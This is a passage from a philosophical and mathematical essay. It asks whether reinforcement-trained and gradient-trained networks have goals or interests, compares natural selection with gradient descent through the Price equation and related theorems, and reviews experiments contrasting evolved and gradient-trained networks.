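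The first description no longer works when a model uses tools, because the environment responds partway through the task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. It runs the tests before editing in four of them, and three of these succeed. It edits straight away in the other four, and only one succeeds. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.5. A simple form of reinforcement learning pushes every choice in an attempt by that attempt's reward minus the average, which is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. The pushes for running the tests first total 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1, and those for editing straight away total −1. An irrelevant habit that appears in two successes and two failures gets a total of zero.

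Running the tests earns no reward by itself, but it becomes more common because of what the model can do after reading the results, just as taking the key depended on the door. Butlin's criterion therefore implies that a language model trained this way can perform actions and have goals. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 set of slides, goes further and describes reinforcement learning algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems.

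Not everything the model writes counts as an action by this criterion. Pretraining still explains most of its grammar and much of its phrasing. It may also explain why the model sometimes ran the tests first, since programmers often write about doing so. In that case, reinforcement explains only why the model now does it more often. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model's goal is to produce working code or merely to pass the checker, since the criterion doesn't settle this.

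Developers can also train one language model to copy records of another's successful attempts, as with the mimic. Two coding assistants could then behave alike on every task their users give them, although only one has goals on Butlin's account.

### Goals in the present

That result is a good reason to consider accounts on which a system's goals depend on its current properties. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if it took one action or another. The account covers machines as well as living things, and it seems to include the planner with the supplied map, which Butlin excludes. The key-taker is a harder case, because it stores a number for taking the key but doesn't represent the door that the key would open.

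van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give history a role, but a more limited one. On their model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its external environment. A language model's accessible history would presumably include the conversation so far, but not the training runs that it has no record of.

Other accounts start from living things. Tugby argues that functions depend on goals, and grounds many goals in *powers*, capacities that a thing has now even if it never uses them. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define a trait's function as its regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. In their example, a new mutation lets a bacterium digest another kind of sugar. The mutation is useful immediately, so they see no reason to wait for generations of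 selection before saying it has a function.

In Dong and Piccinini's account, biological goals are those that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. A trained network's file survives whatever the network outputs, so the network has no goals of this kind. Basing goals on the present therefore doesn't automatically make it easier for machines to have them. That depends on whether the account requires a system to model outcomes or to keep itself alive.

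In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett took another approach, arguing that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational pursuer of goals. For example, a person playing against a chess program can better predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and plays well, even without knowing its code. On this view the key-taker and its mimic have the same goals, because the same assumptions predict both equally well.

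Language models complicate this approach. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) interprets their predictions as relying on approximate inferences about the intentions behind a text, and argues that an idealised language model could serve as a model of agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose someone gives a model the first half of a letter of complaint. Assuming that the writer wants a refund will help predict the second half, but that goal belongs to an imaginary customer, and the same model could go on to write the company's refusal. It may therefore be more useful to attribute goals to the characters in a text than to the network, unless some goal persists across many characters.

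Butlin objects that accounts based on what happens at the moment of choice have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before producing an output. A defender of such accounts could reply that DQN outputs estimates of a future score, whereas AlexNet outputs probabilities of labels. But whether a number is an estimate of a future score seems to depend partly on how the system learned to produce it, so this reply still relies on the system's training history.

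The history-based account is most convincing while a system is still learning. Suppose the key stops fitting the door, so the door now earns nothing. The estimate for opening the door falls first, and the estimate for taking the key follows. After four more games, the key's estimate has fallen from 9 to about 2.8, so the system switches to the coin. A mimic that keeps training on the old recordings continues to take the key until someone gives it new recordings.

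This difference disappears once both systems are frozen. Like the three Othello networks, they would behave identically if they had the same parameters, whatever their histories. Butlin's account is therefore more useful for explaining how a system acquired its tendencies, and how further training of the same kind would change them, than for predicting what a frozen system will do.

### Plants, cars and knives

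If a trained system has goals, or parts with functions, things might go well or badly *for* it. Environmental philosophers have debated a similar question about plants. Acid harms a maple tree, even though a maple presumably doesn't care about anything. Those who think the tree still has interests distinguish *having* an interest in something from *taking* an interest in it, and hold that only taking an interest requires a mind.

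Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, base a plant's interests on its selection history. Flowers make nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to their ancestors, so attracting pollinators is one of a flower's ends. Whatever helps a plant achieve its ends is good for it. But people also choose a car's parts for their effects, and a car has wheels because wheels let it move. If a history of selection gives plants a good of their own, it seems to give cars one too, and rust would then be bad for a car even after people had died out.

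Basl and Sandler consider several ways to exclude artefacts from having a good of their own, and reject them all. They argue that saying only living things have interests doesn't explain why being alive matters. Some machines, like living things, respond to changes in their own condition, as a computer does when it speeds up its fan. An artefact's ends come from its designer's intentions, but they can still be its own, just as a child's ambition to be a musician would be the child's own even if the parents had somehow predisposed the child to it. Being made for people to use doesn't exclude artefacts either, since people bred blueberry bushes for their fruit and alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes. Basl and Sandler therefore accept that artefacts have a good of their own, but deny that this settles whether anyone ought to take it into account.

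Many philosophers think this conclusion refutes the argument. As Moosavi explains in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, people who say that handwashing is good for a chef's knife typically mean that it helps the knife work, not that it benefits the knife. Gary Varner tried to avoid the problem by allowing only natural selection to create interests. Moosavi replies that Varner doesn't explain why natural selection should be special. Varner's restriction would also exclude synthetic organisms, and it might include clay crystals, which arguably can undergo natural selection.

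An alternative is to base interests on self-maintenance, as the organisational account does with functions. This would exclude knives and network files, but some critics think it would include flames and hurricanes. Moosavi prefers an account of functions that doesn't reduce them to anything else, and argues that it can exclude artefacts, though this makes the argument more limited. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl presents a dilemma for people who think all living things matter morally. He argues that they can't explain why plants have a welfare without appealing to selection history, but that if they do appeal to it, they must extend moral status to many things that nobody wants to give it to.

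The comparison with cars is weaker for trained networks, because developers don't choose a network's parameters as they choose a car's wheels. Moosavi quotes a definition from Basl under which an organism has an end only if there was selection for that end among individuals in an ancestral population. A network trained by gradient descent doesn't meet this condition, because it has no ancestral population.

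One solution is to appeal to the developers' intentions, so that a translation network has a good of its own in the same sense as a knife. Another is to say that learning from feedback creates ends, as it creates functions on Shea's account. A network's good would then depend on its own training, which has odd results. DQN loses its ability to play one game when engineers train it on another. The new training might be bad for DQN because it frustrates the old end, or it might just give DQN a different end. A maple doesn't raise this problem, because its ends come from its ancestors and don't change during its lifetime.

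### Interests and feelings

Writing alone in 2014, Basl accepted that machines without minds may have interests, but argued that these hardly matter. Using a machine for its intended purpose usually serves its ends anyway. When there is a conflict, he thinks the legitimate interests of beings with attitudes and preferences take priority. For example, a person who doesn't want children may choose to be sterilised, although this frustrates the ends of some of their organs. Basl also imagines biologists growing and then destroying a million trees out of curiosity about the origins of plant life. He thinks this would be permissible if it had no other bad effects, even though it would frustrate a huge number of the trees' interests. He concludes that people may recycle their computers without worrying about the computers' interests.

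Basl admits that the example of the trees won't persuade someone who already thinks trees matter a great deal. It also doesn't cover destroying things for no good reason. He replies that few people want to do that, and that it would usually be wrong on other grounds.

According to Moosavi, sentientists such as Peter Singer deny that mindless things have interests, because they hold that only beings capable of suffering and enjoyment can have them. They regard talk of what is good for a maple as a metaphor or a projection of our own interests. In practice they would agree with Basl about computers, because interests that are almost always outweighed make little difference to what anyone should do. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* instead proposes a scale on which a thing with a good of its own has a low level of moral status and a sentient thing has a higher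 one.

In the game with the key, the reward was just a number that raised other numbers, but the word "reward" suggests something pleasant, which can make reinforcement learning seem to bring machines closer to sentience. In his 2026 slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of what else it would need to have experiences that feel good or bad. His initial idea is that such experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. A high estimate for taking the key might be a simple version of such a representation, but a system could have that estimate without having any experience.

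Butlin's earlier criterion could therefore show that a language model has goals without showing that it minds failing to reach them. In the slides he describes sentience as arguably sufficient, and possibly necessary, for a being to matter morally in its own right. Basl's advice about recycling applies only to machines without minds. He thinks people would have to take a machine's welfare into account if it were conscious and had attitudes towards what happened to it.

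## Mathematical links between natural selection and gradient descent

On Garson's theory, only the products of selection have functions, so it matters whether gradient descent is selection or only resembles it. None of the definitions considered so far makes the training of a single network a clear case of selection. But several researchers have shown that the equations for natural selection and gradient descent have the same form, or that under certain assumptions selection follows the same path as gradient descent. If the two were mathematically the same process, it would be odd to say that only one of them produces adaptations.

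### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population. Suppose half the finches on an island have beaks 9 mm deep and half have beaks 11 mm deep, so the average is 10 mm. In a drought, 10% of the shallow-beaked birds and 30% of the deep-beaked birds survive. A quarter of the survivors then have 9 mm beaks and three quarters have 11 mm beaks, so the average is 10.5 mm.

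To write this generally, let *q* be the share of the population that belongs to a type, θ its trait value and *w* its relative fitness. Relative fitness is the type's success divided by the average success, so here it is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for shallow beaks and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for deep ones. After selection each type's share is *wq*. Offspring may also differ from their parents, by an amount Δθ. The new average is the sum of *wq*(θ + Δθ) over all types, and the old average is the sum of *q*θ. Subtracting the old from the new gives

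Δθ̄ = Σ*q*(*w* − 1)θ + Σ*qw*Δθ.

Because the average of *w* is 1, the sum containing (*w* − 1) is the covariance of fitness with the trait. The equation becomes

Δθ̄ = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w*Δθ).

To find a covariance, one multiplies each individual's deviations from the averages of the two quantities, then averages the products. The product is −0.5 × −1 = 0.5 for shallow-beaked birds and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for deep-beaked birds, so the covariance is 0.5 mm, which is the change in average beak depth.

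The covariance is often called the selection term. E(*w*Δθ) is called the transmission term because it covers changes between parents and offspring. On Daphne Major, the survivors' beaks were on average 0.53 mm deeper than the pre-drought average, and the chicks' beaks were on average 0.14 mm shallower than the survivors'. If all the survivors bred equally, the selection term was +0.53 mm and the transmission term was −0.14 mm. They add up to 0.39 mm, the difference between the pre-drought average of 9.31 mm and the chicks' average of 9.70 mm.

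### From covariance to slope

In a plot of fitness against a trait, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is their covariance divided by the trait's variance. The selection term is therefore the variance multiplied by the slope. In the example, every beak is 1 mm from the average, so the variance is 1. Relative fitness rises by 1 over 2 mm, so the slope is 0.5 and the selection term is again 0.5.

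Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by something, namely the step size. Suppose a trait *x* follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.04, and fitness is proportional to exp(0.5*x*). Multiplying the bell curve by exp(0.5*x*) gives the same bell curve shifted by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. A network with one parameter, on a slope of 0.5, would also move by 0.02 if its step size were 0.04. (The slope here is that of performance, which training raises. Lowering a loss is the same with the sign reversed.)

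The variance differs from the step size, though, because selection depends on differences between individuals. If every individual has the same value of *x*, the variance is zero and selection can't move the average, however steep the slope. Gradient descent doesn't need this variation, since it updates a single value of *x* at each step.

Selection can also run out of variation. The variance in the example stays at 0.04 only because a perfect bell curve has endless tails. After 100 generations the average would have moved by 2, or ten standard deviations, and no real population contains individuals that far out. A real population would need new mutations to keep evolving, whereas the step size in gradient descent stays at 0.04 until the developer changes it.

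When there are several traits, the equation becomes

Δθ̄ = **Mf**,

where **M** is the table of all the traits' variances and covariances (the covariance matrix). **f** is the selection gradient, which lists the slope of fitness for each trait with the others held fixed. Biologists call this the Lande equation. Suppose beak depth and beak width each have a variance of 0.04 and their covariance is 0.01, but only width affects survival:

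| | Slope | Change under selection | Change under gradient descent, step size 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Width | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Selection for wider beaks also makes beaks deeper, even though depth makes no difference to survival, because birds with wide beaks tend to have deep ones too. The selection gradient for depth is zero, but multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix turns selection on width into a change in depth. Plain gradient descent doesn't multiply by this matrix, so it would leave depth unchanged.

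### Frank's law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank builds on this resemblance. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, writes the change in a set of traits or parameters as

Δθ = **Mf** + **b** + ξ.

The *force* **f** is usually the slope of performance. The *metric* **M** rescales the force in different directions. The *bias* **b** covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Many procedures fit this form:

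| Procedure | Force | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness for each trait | Covariance matrix of the traits |
| Gradient descent | Slope of performance for each parameter | One step size for all parameters |
| Newton's method | Slope of performance for each parameter | Inverse of the curvature |
| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy | Estimate from the scores of sampled variants | Covariance matrix that the program keeps adjusting |

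Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, so its steps are longer where the slope changes more slowly. For the loss (*x* − 3)², the slope at *x* = 0 is −6 and the curvature is 2, so the method moves 6/2 = 3 and reaches the minimum in one step. Adam, an optimiser that developers often use to train neural networks, adds momentum to gradient descent and scales the step separately for each parameter.

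Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". He says it is "not an empirical hypothesis", so no experiment could refute it. He thinks it is useful because it shows what different algorithms have in common, so that people who work on one can borrow from another.

Because the law is a notation, it also fits processes that nobody would call selection or learning. Suppose a cup of coffee at 80 °C stands in a room at 20 °C and loses a tenth of the remaining temperature difference every minute, so it cools by 6 °C in the first minute. If "performance" is defined as −½(*T* − 20)², its slope at 80 °C is −60, and multiplying that by a metric of 0.1 gives the same 6 °C drop. Any change that **Mf** does not account for can go into **b**.

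Frank also shows that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, has the same form. Suppose a doctor thinks two diagnoses are equally likely, and a test result is three times as probable under the second as under the first. The doctor should now give them probabilities of 25% and 75%. The same calculation gave the shares of shallow and deep beaks after the imaginary drought, although Bayesian updating involves no death or reproduction.

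Frank points out that as a population narrows around its average, the slope of the best-fitting line becomes an ordinary gradient. But the variances also shrink towards zero, so **Mf** shrinks too. To describe a single network that keeps moving, he uses a metric that doesn't come from a population. He acknowledges that natural processes set the covariance matrix in biology, whereas people choose the metric in an algorithm. The equation keeps its form, but it no longer includes the variation among individuals, which is what the dispute about selection concerns.

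If one applies the original Price equation literally to a single network, the covariance is zero because there is no variation, so all the change falls under transmission. With more than one network, the equation separates change due to selection from change due to transmission. Suppose a developer has two networks with one parameter each, at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the loss is (*x* − 3)². One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves them to 0.6 and 1.4. The developer then deletes the worse network and copies the better one, so both are at 1.4.

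The average has risen by 0.9, from 0.5 to 1.4. The networks have relative fitnesses of 0 and 2, so the selection term, which is the contribution of the developer's choice, is ½[(−1)(−0.5) + (1)(0.5)] = 0.5. The transmission term, which is the contribution of training, is ½[0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4] = 0.4.

The Price equation can distinguish selection from gradient descent, provided the population has already been defined. But it can't identify causes. If lightning happened to kill mostly shallow-beaked finches, the covariance between beak depth and fitness would be positive even though deeper beaks hadn't protected the survivors.

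### Selection with very small mutations

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves that a process of random change and selection can follow the path of gradient descent, which is a stronger link than a shared notation. The paper analyses a program that trains one network without calculating any slopes. The program adds a small random number to each parameter and checks the loss. If the loss has not risen, the program keeps the change. If the loss has risen by Δ*U*, the program keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ*U*) and otherwise restores the old parameters. A larger β makes the program less likely to keep a change that raises the loss.

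They proved that as the mutations get smaller, the parameters behave as they would under gradient descent with added noise. The learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations.

The one-parameter example shows why. At *x* = 0, the loss (*x* − 3)² is 9 and its slope is −6. Suppose β is 1 and each mutation is either +0.01 or −0.01. The program always keeps +0.01 because it lowers the loss. A mutation of −0.01 raises the loss by 0.0601, so the program keeps it about 94.2% of the time. The average move is about (0.01 − 0.00942)/2 = 0.00029, close to the formula's prediction of 0.00005 × 6 = 0.0003. With mutations ten times as large, the match is poor, since the average move is 0.023 and the formula predicts 0.03.

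A single run looks much less like gradient descent than the average does. In the example, *x* jumps by 0.01 at nearly every step, but its average progress per step is only 0.0003, so the progress takes roughly a thousand steps to outweigh the random wandering.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. In some tests, the program kept only changes that did not raise the loss. Under this stricter rule, the average step has the direction of the gradient but a fixed length, however steep the loss is. A network with 90 parameters matched gradient descent closely on average over 1,000 runs, except in some of its largest parameters. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. In another test, the program also kept some harmful changes. Single runs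 then looked little like gradient descent, although their average still roughly followed it. These networks were small and the task was easy, but the proof holds for any network design if the mutations are small enough. The required size has to be found by trial for each network.

The program needs only one network at a time, like the lock with 23 wheels. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic prove a related result for programs that try many variants at each step and keep the best. Each step approaches a gradient step as the number of variants grows without limit. The proof assumes that the steps are tiny, the loss is smooth and its slope is not zero. Within a tiny distance, the best move is straight down the gradient, and unlimited random sampling will eventually try that direction. The result doesn't cover methods that blend variants, including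 several well-known evolution strategies and genetic algorithms with recombination.

The condition "without limit" is hard to meet because random changes rarely point close to the gradient when a network has many parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 45 degrees, the chance is 1 in 4 with two parameters, about 1 in 7 with three, and about 1 in 10¹⁶ with 100. Random changes nearly perpendicular to the gradient can still be useful, since about half of all very small changes lower the loss a little. But for a network of realistic size, a finite batch of variants won't contain anything close to a gradient step.

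Three simple models extend the same idea to living things. In the simplest, each parent has two offspring, and one of them founds the next generation. Suppose the offspring differ from the parent by +0.1 and −0.1 in a trait, and the fitter one wins 51% of the time. The average step is 0.51 × 0.1 − 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.002. If fitness rose twice as steeply with the trait, the fitter one would win about 52% of the time and the average step would be 0.004. The average step is therefore proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent. When there are many traits and mutations are equally likely in every direction, movements at right angles to the fitness gradient cancel out on average.

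Another model allows a large population, but mutations are so rare that each one spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears. The population then moves one step at a time, like the single line of descent. The remaining model allows many mutations to spread at once, as long as sex or some other exchange of genes eventually mixes them in every combination. Each mutation then spreads or dies out independently of the others, and if the mutations have tiny effects, those effects add up to a gradient step.

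All three models assume that traits vary continuously, that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and that the relation between traits and fitness never changes. The last assumption fails for the Grants' finches, because changes in the food supply kept changing which beaks were better. Fitness can also depend on the rest of the population. When females are scarce, parents who have daughters tend to have more grandchildren, so neither sex takes over, and no fixed slope describes this. The models also leave out mate choice, learning during life, culture, genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome, and the splitting of one species into two. The last omission is especially awkward because a population that splits no longer follows a single path.

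### Reinforcement learning and replicator dynamics

Economists found another link between learning and selection in game theory. Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members follow different strategies, where the success of each strategy can depend on how common the others are. Its best-known rule is the replicator equation, which *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) writes as

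d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ[(*Px*)ᵢ − *x*ᵀ*Px*].

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy *i*, (*Px*)ᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and *x*ᵀ*Px* is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above this average, and it grows faster the more common the strategy already is.

A learner can follow the same equation without any population. Suppose the pigeon in the box pecks or scratches with probability 0.5 each, and pecking brings a reward of 0.8 and scratching one of 0.4. In a rule called *cross learning*, each reward increases the probability of the action that earned it. The increase is the learning rate times the reward times the probability of doing something else.

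With a learning rate of 0.1, a peck raises the probability of pecking by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. A scratch lowers it by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. Each happens half the time, so the average change is +0.01. The replicator equation gives the same answer. Pecking has a share of 0.5 and its payoff exceeds the average of 0.6 by 0.2, so with the same learning rate the change is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a model of this kind converges to the replicator equation as its steps shrink and learning becomes continuous. They described the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory. In an earlier working paper, they found that their model of biological evolution reaches the replicator equation in this limit, but their learning model does so only under certain conditions.

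In a later learning model, from *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011), the replicator equation holds only when one parameter is zero. Otherwise an extra term pushes the actions towards equal probability. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), the early studies mainly covered one-off games, in which an action brings a payoff but does not change the situation. They therefore leave out cases like the key and the door, where an action brings a payoff only through what it makes possible later. Researchers have since extended the approach to games in which the situation changes.

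*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) shows that several reinforcement learning schemes lead to the replicator equation. Behaviour that follows the equation could therefore have come from any of these schemes, or from reproduction rather than learning.

Still, the link shows that reinforcement learning depends on variation among actions much as natural selection depends on variation among individuals. In the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero because its rate of change is a multiple of that share, *x*ᵢ. Similarly, a learner that never tries an action never gets rewarded for it.

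Pretraining doesn't require the model to produce the correct word, because the text supplies it. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the correct word. Pretraining raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. In a simple form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct word and 0 for any other, the average increase is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), because the model gets the reward only when it produces the word. If *p* is 0.001, these values are 0.999 and 0.000999, so the increase is a thousand times larger in pretraining.

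### Evolution as a kind of learning

*Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) reverses the comparison and treats evolution as a kind of learning. It proposes seven principles for any universe in which observers could evolve. The most basic is that every evolving system has a loss function that falls during evolution, which the paper uses as the equivalent of fitness. Others are that some variables change much more slowly than others, that systems can copy themselves, and that slowly changing levels absorb information from faster ones.

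On this theory, life needs at least three timescales: a fast one for the environment, a slower one for the organism's body and behaviour, and the slowest for its genes. The slowest variables become digital, as DNA is, and become able to replicate. Natural selection begins once copies multiply at different rates depending on their loss. The theory is appealing partly because it might explain where selection came from. Standard evolutionary theory starts with things that can already copy themselves accurately, but in modern cells the machinery for accurate copying is a product of evolution.

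However, the theory assumes much of what a sceptic would want proved. It starts from the principle that a loss function exists, which Vanchurin and colleagues admit might look almost trivial in such a general form. They also say that selection is the only efficient way to solve complex optimisation problems, and list stochastic gradient descent as one form of selection. This makes gradient descent a form of selection by definition, but doesn't address its lack of competing variants.

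Selection also doesn't always lower a fixed loss. In a population with three strategies that beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, paper spreads when rock is common, then scissors, then rock again. Under the replicator equation, the share of each strategy eventually returns to its starting value. Any loss that depends only on these shares must return to its starting value too, so it can't fall throughout the cycle. A loss that changed with the population could avoid this problem, but it would no longer explain why evolution goes in one direction rather than another.

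### Information in a single step

Even where selection and gradient descent follow the same average path, they use very different amounts of information. One backward pass gives the slope for every parameter, whereas testing a variant gives only one number, its score. Comparing that score with the original's gives an estimate of the slope in one random direction, but not the slope for each parameter.

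Suppose a network has a million parameters and a program tests 1,000 random variants of it. The program can estimate the gradient by averaging the variants' changes, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered the score. Even if the scores contain no error, the estimate will typically be about 88 degrees away from the true gradient. Getting within 45 degrees takes about a million tests. This is one reason evolution strategies usually need more computation than gradient descent, although networks trained with them can do better in practice than these figures suggest.

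Natural selection has the same limitation. Each of the 751 finches in Stratton's table either survived the drought or didn't. Those outcomes are enough to measure how survival depended on beak depth, but not to separate the effects of thousands of genes. Evolution doesn't require anyone to measure these effects, but the shortage of information can still let harmless or slightly harmful variants spread along with useful ones.

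Stochastic gradient descent also uses samples, and Frank calls it a quasi-population method because it averages the slopes from a batch of training examples. However, the batch is a population of pictures or texts, not of networks. These examples differ from one another, but none of them survives or reproduces at the expense of the rest.

Testing variants has the advantage of working where there is no slope to follow. Kucharavy and colleagues give the example of *hard attention*, in which a network makes an all-or-nothing choice about which part of its input to use. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves that choice the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and plain gradient descent can't train the network to choose better. Selection can still work, as long as some variants do better than others.

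### Equal paths and unequal causes

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) sorts the links between game theory and reinforcement learning into three strengths, which are useful for judging claims of mathematical equivalence. In a *definitional identity*, two models are the same object under different names. In an *exact reduction*, a theorem translates one model into the other and preserves what matters, which for games is the value of each strategy. In a *structural analogy*, the models share a form, but the translation loses something that matters or needs an assumption that often fails. Garrido-Merchán insists that a similar form alone never makes two models equivalent.

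By this standard, Frank's law is an identity about how to write down change, but it links natural selection to gradient descent only by structural analogy. The small-mutation theorems come closer to exact reductions, as long as their assumptions hold and only the average movement of the parameters matters. But biologists who call a trait an adaptation are claiming that it exists because individuals with it did better than individuals without it, not that the average moved in a certain direction. None of these translations preserves this claim about why the trait exists.

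Even when the average path matches gradient descent, individual runs can end up somewhere else. Let the loss be (*x*² − 9)², which has two minima, at −3 and 3, with a hump between them. Gradient descent that starts at the top of the hump, *x* = 0, never moves, because the slope there is zero. Whitelam's program mutates *x* and soon leaves the hump, going left in half the runs and right in the other half. With a strict β, nearly every run reaches a loss close to zero, whereas gradient descent stays at 81. Yet the average of *x* over all the runs stays at 0, exactly as under gradient descent. Adding noise to gradient descent would remove the discrepancy, and the theorem does include noise. But the noice in ordinary training comes from sampling the data, and it need not be equal in all directions, as the theorem's noise is.

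A defender of the equivalence could reply that science often ignores differences in mechanism. Helium and carbon dioxide consist of different particles, but both are called gases, and at low pressure they obey nearly the same gas law. Perhaps "adaptation" should likewise cover any process that moves a system towards better performance. Someone who accepts Shea's account of functions can agree with much of this, because on that account what matters is that consequences shape the system. The mathematics supports that view to the extent that both natural selection and gradient descent multiply a slope of performance by something else. But the coffee also has a slope, and the equation doesn't contain the information needed to exclude it, which is that performance causes the change in networks and finches, while in the coffee "performance" is just a label someone attached to the temperature.

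An experimenter could tell the two processes apart. Natural selection stops if every variant in a population is made identical and mutation is prevented, but gradient descent can continue because it needs only one set of parameters. If the slopes become impossible to calculate, only natural selection can continue. The small-mutation theorems don't remove this difference, because they require mutations to be nonzero, however small.

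## Experiments comparing evolved and gradient-trained networks

Selection and gradient descent respond differently to interference while they run, but the networks they produce might still be alike. The theorems about small mutations don't settle this, because working programs often use larger mutations. A direct test is to give both methods the same task and compare the results. Researchers have done this with simulated molecules, with small networks that draw pictures and with language models, though most of these comparisons also changed something besides the method.

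### Forty simulated mixtures

Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov (2025), in *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks*, simulated mixtures of molecules that bind to one another in pairs. Such a mixture can compute because molecules compete for partners. Suppose molecules A and B are equally common and bind just strongly enough to leave half of A free. If the same amount of C is added, and C binds to B as strongly as A does, C takes up some of the B and the free share of A rises to 64%. The amount of free A therefore indicates how much C is present.

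The simulated mixtures had to distinguish three "cocktails" of six input molecules, despite random noise in the concentrations. Each cocktail had its own output molecule, which was supposed to stay mostly free when that cocktail was present and mostly bound otherwise. The binding strengths acted as the network's weights.

In the evolutionary runs, the program made variants by randomly changing the binding strengths and the concentration of the hidden molecules, which are neither inputs nor outputs. In each of 400 rounds, it tested the variants on a batch of cocktails and kept only the best one as the parent of the next round. This makes the process much closer to natural selection than evolution strategies are. In the other runs, gradient descent adjusted the mixture.

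The two methods performed almost equally well across many sets of cocktails and noise levels, though gradient descent did slightly better. To compare the structures, Tkachenko and colleagues ran each method 20 times on one set of cocktails. No two runs produced the same wiring. Five of the strongest links recurred in most of the gradient descent runs, but only two links were constant across the evolutionary runs. The hidden molecules reached their maximum permitted concentration in every gradient descent run but in none of the evolutionary ones.

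That one concentration would be enough to sort all 40 mixtures by origin, even though the mixtures work about equally well. But selection may not have caused the difference. The evolutionary program changed the concentration by preset dilution factors, and a different rule might have let it reach the maximum too. The evolved networks' sparseness has a similar explanation. The program never selected for sparseness, but mutations in the simulation weakened bonds more often than they strengthened them, and the stronger this bias was, the fewer strong links the network had.

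### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger difference. Each network in the study draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and giving its colour. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated the networks behind them to make the next 15. Mutations could add neurons and connections as well as change weights. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

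Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that computes the same function. They then took a second network with the same layout and random starting weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to draw the same skull. Its picture looks identical to the first network's.

The networks are very different inside. A hidden neuron has a value at every pixel, so its activity also forms a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the left and right halves of these pictures don't match until the output layer.

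Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time in each network. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the face stayed largely intact. In the gradient-trained network, changing any single weight distorted the picture without any recognisable meaning. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side.

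They call the kind of organisation found in the gradient-trained networks a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. For example, the function |*x*| turns both −2 and 2 into 2. A unified network could compute it as *k* × |*x*| with *k* = 1, while a fractured one could use a weight *a* for positive inputs and a separate weight *b* for negative ones, both equal to 1. The two networks give the same outputs until a weight changes. Halving *k* changes the output to 1 for both inputs, but halving *a* changes it only for the input 2.

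This evidence covers three pictures, and the researchers judged by eye which changes were meaningful. They published all the single-weight changes so readers can check their selection. Changing one weight at a time would miss any orderly features spread over many weights of the gradient-trained network, so they also changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the gradient-trained one still did not.

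### Confounds in the Picbreeder comparison

The evolved skull differs from its copy in more than having been through selection:

- **It had no fixed target.** Symmetry appeared in its ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull. Gradient descent headed straight for the finished picture.
- **It grew its own wiring.** Picbreeder networks started small and gained parts gradually. The second network received the finished layout all at once. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original, unlayered wiring, it got stuck in all three attempts.
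- **People chose the parents.** People tend to like symmetry. They also continue from pictures whose offspring are interesting, so a network that mutated in coherent ways probably left more descendants.

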